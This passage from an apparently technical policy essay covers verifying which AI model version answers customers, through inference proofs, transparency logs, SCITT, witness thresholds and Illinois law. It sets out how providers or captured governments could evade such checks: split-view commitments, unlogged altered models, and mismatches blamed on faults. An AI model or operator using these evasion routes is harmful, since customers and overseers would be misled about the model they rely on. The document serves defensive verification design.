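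The calculation assumes that the proof always exposes a false answer. FlashProve's default rule falls far short of this because it checks only one token. If the cheaper model is an 8-bit copy like those in Solberg's comparison, it picks a different token from the original model only 4.5% to 6.1% of the time. Customers would then have a 99% chance of catching the service only after roughly 7.5 to 10 million answers, instead of 460,000.

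Floating-point serving would make some honest answers fail the check. At the mismatch rates that Solberg reports for FlashProve, 68 to 94 of every 1,000 honest answers would fail on that one token. The provider's swaps would add at most ten failures, so customers could not tell a cheating provider from an honest one. The figures in the table hold only if the provider serves the whole-number version and the proof covers enough of each answer.

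Random selection across a whole service also does little to protect a single target. If the provider alters all 500 answers it gives the ministry in a month, the chance of selecting at least one is 39%. The ministry would do better to choose which answers need proof, such as a random one in every ten and any that affect an important decision.

### Why the commitment needs a log

A valid proof connects an answer to a commitment, but the customer still has to know which model the commitment belongs to. Suppose a laboratory publishes commitment A on its website but sends one customer, a ministry, commitment B, which belongs to an altered model. It then answers the ministry's requests with the altered model and attaches proofs against B. Every proof the ministry checks is valid, and so is every proof a journalist checks against A. This is called a split view, and stronger cryptography would not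 expose it because none of the proofs is false.

The ministry and the journalist would discover the deception if they compared commitments. A transparency log does this for everyone, if the customer's program takes the commitment for a named version from the log and refuses any other. The log can store a 32-byte hash instead of all 6.5 megabytes. If the laboratory logged both A and B under the same version name, monitors would see two entries where they expected one.

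FlashProve complicates that test because each proof uses up a little of the randomness that hides the weights. According to Solberg, this limits a commitment to at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. A service that proved a million answers a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days. A second commitment for the same version would then be normal, and because commitments hide the weights, outsiders could not tell a renewal from an altered model. An evaluator with access to the weights would have to check and sign each new commitment. If the service proved only 1 in 1,000 of its million daily answers, one commitment would last about 45 years.

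Song designed the commitment in FlashProve-Next so that repeated use does not weaken it. Sable's commitment is a plain Merkle root. It can be used for any number of proofs, and anyone with an open-weight model's files can recompute it. A log can therefore follow the Go database's rule of one value for each version.

Evaluators could also use proofs to confirm that the model they test is the one the public receives, as Anthropic suggests. The evaluator would request proofs during its tests, check them against the logged commitment, and sign that log entry along with its results. When the ministry later checks a proof against the same entry, it learns that the evaluator's results apply to the model that answered.

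## Who writes, watches and enforces a release log

An evaluator's signature on a log entry is useful to the ministry only if somebody runs the log, other people check it, and the ministry's software refuses models that are missing from it. For web certificates, organisations already run and check the logs, and browser makers enforce their use. No such arrangement covers AI releases as a whole, although existing organisations could do most of the work.

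### Who could do each job

| Job | Candidates | What they could know | What would compromise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, who runs the log | A model hub, a cloud company, a non-profit foundation | Every entry and who submitted it, but not the weights | Selling models of its own, or an order from its home government |
| Witness, who countersigns the log's state | Universities, newspapers, foreign regulators | Only that the log has grown without other changes | An order that reaches many witnesses at once |
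| Monitor, who reads the entries | Independent evaluators, government AI institutes, large customers | For open weights, whether the files match. For closed models, little without the developer's help | Relying on the developer for access or income |
| Enforcer, who refuses unlogged versions | Makers of serving software, cloud companies, government buyers | Whether the version in front of them has an entry | Needing the model too much to refuse it |

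An operator that sells models has a reason to cheat. For example, Hugging Face is a natural place to host the log, but if NVIDIA completes its purchase, Hugging Face will belong to a company that publishes its own models. Witnesses would expose an operator that rewrote the log, but the operator could still delay a rival's entries, so developers should be able to use more than one log.

A witness has the easiest job, and a university or a small country's regulator could afford to do it. What matters is how many witnesses one government controls. Suppose there are n witnesses, and d of them would sign whatever the government told them to. Any two groups of t witnesses share at least 2t − n members. If software requires t signatures, a government can't get both a public and a false branch signed as long as

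2t − n > d

A simple majority is therefore enough only when every witness is honest. If three of five signatures are required, one corrupt witness could sign both branches while the other four split evenly between them, giving each branch three signatures. If two of seven witnesses are corrupt, the software should require five signatures, which the five honest witnesses can supply even if the other two refuse to sign.

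Monitoring a closed model requires access to the developer's servers. *AViD Workshop 2026* names the government-run UK AI Security Institute and the independent organisations METR, Apollo and SecureBio as evaluators that already work with developers. Any of them could sign log entries. But a developer may not invite back an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing mismatch, and a government institute is a poor check on its own government. Large customers are more independent of the developer, but they don't have access to its servers.

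The enforcer is the hardest role to fill. For open-weight models, serving software such as KServe or a cloud company could refuse to load an unlogged version, much as Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. For a closed model, only the customer can refuse, with the help of hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof. One small customer has little influence, but a government could write the requirement into every contract. The contracts would need a fallback, such as the right to stay on the last logged version for a month. Otherwise the government would probably waive the rule the first time an urgent update arrived without a log entry.

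### SCITT, a general design for such logs

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a general design for logs of this kind, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, treat Certificate Transparency as one instance of it. A laboratory could use SCITT to log a closed model as follows:

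1. The laboratory writes a statement about the model, such as the commitment to its weights. It names itself as the issuer and lab-model-7.2 as the subject, and signs the whole statement.
2. It sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which is SCITT's name for the log's operator.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of rules about which statements it accepts.
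4. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log includes it.
5. The laboratory attaches the receipt to the statement. The ministry's program can check both without contacting the service.

Other issuers can make statements about the same subject. An evaluator could add its test results, and a foreign regulator could add a warning, even one that contradicts the laboratory. The ministry would decide whom to believe. Outsiders need more than a hash to make sense of a closed model's entry, so SCITT suits such a model better than the Go database does.

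The registration policy could also help monitors. A service may check the existing log before accepting a statement, so it could reject a second commitment under the same version name. Operators may change their policies at any time, but they have to record each policy in the log, so monitors can see if an operator removes a rule.

SCITT requires every service to provide inclusion proofs, but lets operators choose whether to provide the short consistency proofs that witnesses use. Birkholz and colleagues also allow an operator whose signing key has leaked to roll the log back to a point before the leak. An operator could falsely claim a leak to remove an awkward entry. Witnesses who kept the earlier heads could show that the log had shrunk, and anyone with a copy of the entry and its receipt could show what the operator had removed.

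The architecture became RFC 9943 in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first formal step on the IETF's standards track. Some supporting documents were still unfinished in late November. According to the IETF page that tracks them, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust*, the specification for how programs communicate with a service was with the editors, and the IETF's approving body was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December. The page also lists 39 related documents. Most are proposals from individuals, and many are about recording what AI agents do. One, dated 2 November, concerns the release of model weights. Being listed doesn't mean that the IETF supports a proposal.

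### A draft that follows a model from data to answer

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a chain of signed records that would link each answer to the model's training data. Sharif works at CyberSecAI, a London company, and submitted the draft to the IETF as an individual in March. It was due to expire on 2 October.

| Record | What the provider signs |
|---|---|
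| Training data | The root of a Merkle tree of all the documents |
| Weights | The hash of the weights |
| Quantization, if any | The hashes of both versions, and the rounding error in each layer |
| Deployment | The hash of the weights on a server, an attestation from its hardware, and the public key that will sign its answers |
| Answer | The hashes of the request, the answer and the weights, with the time and a serial number |

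Each record contains the hash of the one before it. If the ministry disputed an answer, an auditor could trace that answer from its signature back to the training data. The provider could not deny having given that answer to that request.

The draft's weak point is that the provider vouches for everything. Customers fetch its public keys from its own website, and the draft specifies no public log and no witnesses. A dishonest provider could therefore show the ministry different keys and records from those it shows other customers. Sharif includes an optional last step in which customers compare the hash of the weights with those of known good versions, but the draft doesn't settle where the list of good versions comes from. A log could supply that list.

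The provider also removes old keys from its website, after a recommended 30 days, and keeps them in its own archive, so a customer who wanted to prove something about an answer a year later would need to have saved the key. Logging each deployment record through SCITT would keep the key public. Sharif's plain hashes would also need a salt to suit closed models.

In a related proposal at the IETF (2026), attested hardware signs a receipt for each answer. The proposal leaves the connection to transparency logs for a later version.

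### What the law already requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

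The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires several documents that a log entry could make more useful.

| What the developer has to do | What the text leaves out | What a log could add |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model | Any hash or version identifier | A commitment that ties the report to one set of weights |
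| Hire an independent auditor every year | A list of the versions the auditor examined | The auditor's signature on particular entries |
| Publish the audit report with redactions, and keep the full text while a model is in use and for five more years | Any way to check later that the full text is the original | A salted hash of the full report |
| Describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes | A public record of those weights | A dated commitment |

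The developer's own framework describes when a change is large enough to need a new report. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle and did not announce it, so a developer in the same position might decide that it didn't need to publish a report. A log that recorded every change to the model's weights would let outsiders question that decision.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, so the audit could pass without anyone hashing a server. The developer may also restrict what the auditor writes down, copies or takes away, which could include the salt and hash that an evaluator needs to prove a later swap. The law could fix this by letting auditors keep both.

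The law would not apply to the ministry's altered model in any case. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A model that played down evidence against a politician's friends would do neither. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the smallest covered company's revenue, and the fine for later ones is up to $3 million.

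Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as harmonised enough to form a national standard in practice. A log format that satisfied one state would therefore probably be useful in the others. Illinois already requires developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". Adding a cryptographic commitment to that file would be a small change. The state agency in charge will report every year from 2029 and may recommend amendments.

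Sharif argues that the chain of signed records would also help companies comply with the EU AI Act, but the fit is loose. Three of the four articles Sharif cites, on record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity, cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and not general-purpose models as such. The fourth, Article 50, mainly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI or looking at AI-made content. It does not require companies to say which version produced the content. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, include keeping technical documentation and showing it to regulators on request. This documentation must include the release date and the number of parameters, but not a hash. When requesting the documents, a regulator could still ask for the salt and hash and compare them with a log.

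Companies have also made voluntary promises. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes Anthropic's commitment, made before FlashProve, to develop a prototype of provable inference. This commitment does not oblige Anthropic to log its model versions or prove Claude's answers.

### When the company is captured

Suppose the head of a laboratory wants to give the ministry an altered model. The laboratory writes the log entries and pays the auditor. It does not control the ministry's software or the foreign witnesses, and it might not control the evaluator.

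If the ministry's program demands an attested commitment that appears in the log with an evaluator's signature, the head of the laboratory has to corrupt the evaluator or get the altered model past the evaluator's tests. Either way, the altered model needs a public log entry. A log helps most in this case, which depends on the ministry insisting on the check.

### When the government is captured

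A government that controlled the laboratory, the log's operator, the evaluators and the ministries could order a version of the model that picks out its opponents' tax returns for investigation, and forbid anyone to log it. The tax office would switch off its check. Witnesses abroad would keep countersigning the log because it would still be consistent, even though it had no entry for the altered model.

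On one view the log is now worthless, because witnesses see only tree heads and can't notice a missing entry. A proposed SCITT profile for recording AI refusals, posted at the IETF (2026), includes the same warning about its own records, that logging alone cannot detect a system that bypasses the log. The log may even help the government, which can point to the clean entry for the public version and invite foreigners to check it.

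The other view is that a log strengthens the evidence insiders could leak. Somebody has to switch off the tax office's check, others have to load the unlogged weights and keep the servers running, and any of them could leak. Without a log, an official can only claim that the model seems to favour the ruling party. With one, the official could copy a hardware-signed statement that names a commitment, and a journalist abroad could confirm that the commitment is missing from the log. The journalist would still need evidence that the statement came from the tax office.

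The laboratory could also publish a signed monthly statement that the log lists every version it serves to anyone. To hide a version, the government would then have to order the laboratory to lie or to stop publishing, and foreigners would notice if the statements stopped. If the courts are still independent, they might refuse to uphold an order to lie even if they would uphold an order to stay silent.

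How much this deters a government depends on whether it needs to hide. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a model from cryptography in which a cheater holds back if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose the government would gain 10 from the tax scheme, would lose 20 if exposed, and faces a 5% chance of a leak each month.

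| Length of the scheme | Chance of a leak | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26% | 5.3 | The scheme pays |
| 24 months | 1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71% | 14.2 | The scheme does not pay |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a short operation before an election is much harder to deter than a permanent one. A log will not deter a government that no longer fears exposure.

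Even a government that fears exposure can blame a mismatch on a fault. Cankaya worries about this because a failed hash comparison does not show whether someone cheated, a bit flipped, or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. The remedy is to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends by attributing the mismatch to error or malice. A captured government would probably refuse to start an investigation, although foreign customers could treat the refusal as a reason to stop buying.

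Cankaya's own design would detect some unlogged deployments directly. It assumes the worst case, a government working with all its domestic companies. Developers would commit every model checkpoint to at least one independent body and could deploy only approved systems, even internally. Devices on the data centre's cables would commit to the traffic, and inspectors would later ask the operator to explain random samples of it. An unapproved model would produce traffic that no approved model could account for. The inspectors would use chips from several suppliers, so that no single manufacturer could deceive them, and guards would watch the building.

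This goes far beyond a log and needs the government's consent. Cankaya intends it for treaties between rivals such as the United States and China, where each side accepts inspection in order to inspect the other. Such a treaty would aim to stop dangerous development. A foreign inspector who came across the tax scheme might have no power to publish it, and the inspector's government might prefer to keep the information for bargaining.

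Foreign witnesses are still worth having because they cost little and preserve earlier records. A government that takes power in 2030 can order the operator to stop logging, but it cannot alter the log heads that witnesses abroad saved in 2028. If that government later falls, investigators could hash the weights on its servers and compare them with commitments it could not rewrite.

### Secrecy, cost and false reassurance

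Developers will object that a log gives away trade secrets. Salted commitments hide the weights, and SCITT lets an issuer log a hash of a sensitive statement instead of its text. Timing is harder to hide. Birkholz and colleagues note that outsiders might combine a log's records with other data to work out the order in which a company built and uploaded its products. Rivals could count a laboratory's trial versions and guess when a launch was near. Developers could reveal less by logging a version only when it first reaches customers, since rivals can often notice the release anyway. But a version used only inside the company would then have no entry, so an altered model for internal use could stay hidden.

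Evaluators pose a different risk to secrecy because they need access. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes work by OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, on audits that don't require the developer to hand over its model or the auditor to hand over its tests, which might include classified material. If this works on frontier models, secrecy will be a weaker excuse for refusing evaluators access.

The log itself would be cheap. If 100 developers each recorded 100 changes a day, at 1 kilobyte per entry, it would grow by about 3.65 gigabytes a year. Ayer's archive of certificate logs takes up 51 terabytes, roughly 14,000 times as much. The main expense would be skilled people to visit, hash and test the models. Illinois makes large developers hire their auditors and forbids them to tie the fee to the result, which seems a reasonable way to pay for log checks too. Auditors would still have a reason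 to please the companies that could rehire them, so a regulator could assign auditors instead.

The most serious objection to a release log is that people may read "logged" as "safe", although registering a statement proves only that its issuer made it. Customers can guard against this by using software that shows which evaluator tested the version and when, and that treats a missing evaluator's signature as a failure.

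If a government bypasses the log, the public record still looks normal, so the operator should state plainly that the log can't show whether unlogged models exist. This weakness is greatest when nobody enforces the log, because a dishonest developer can log one version and still supply unlogged ones to customers who will accept them. It would therefore be sensible to start with a few large buyers who refuse unlogged versions, even if the log at first covers only the models they use.
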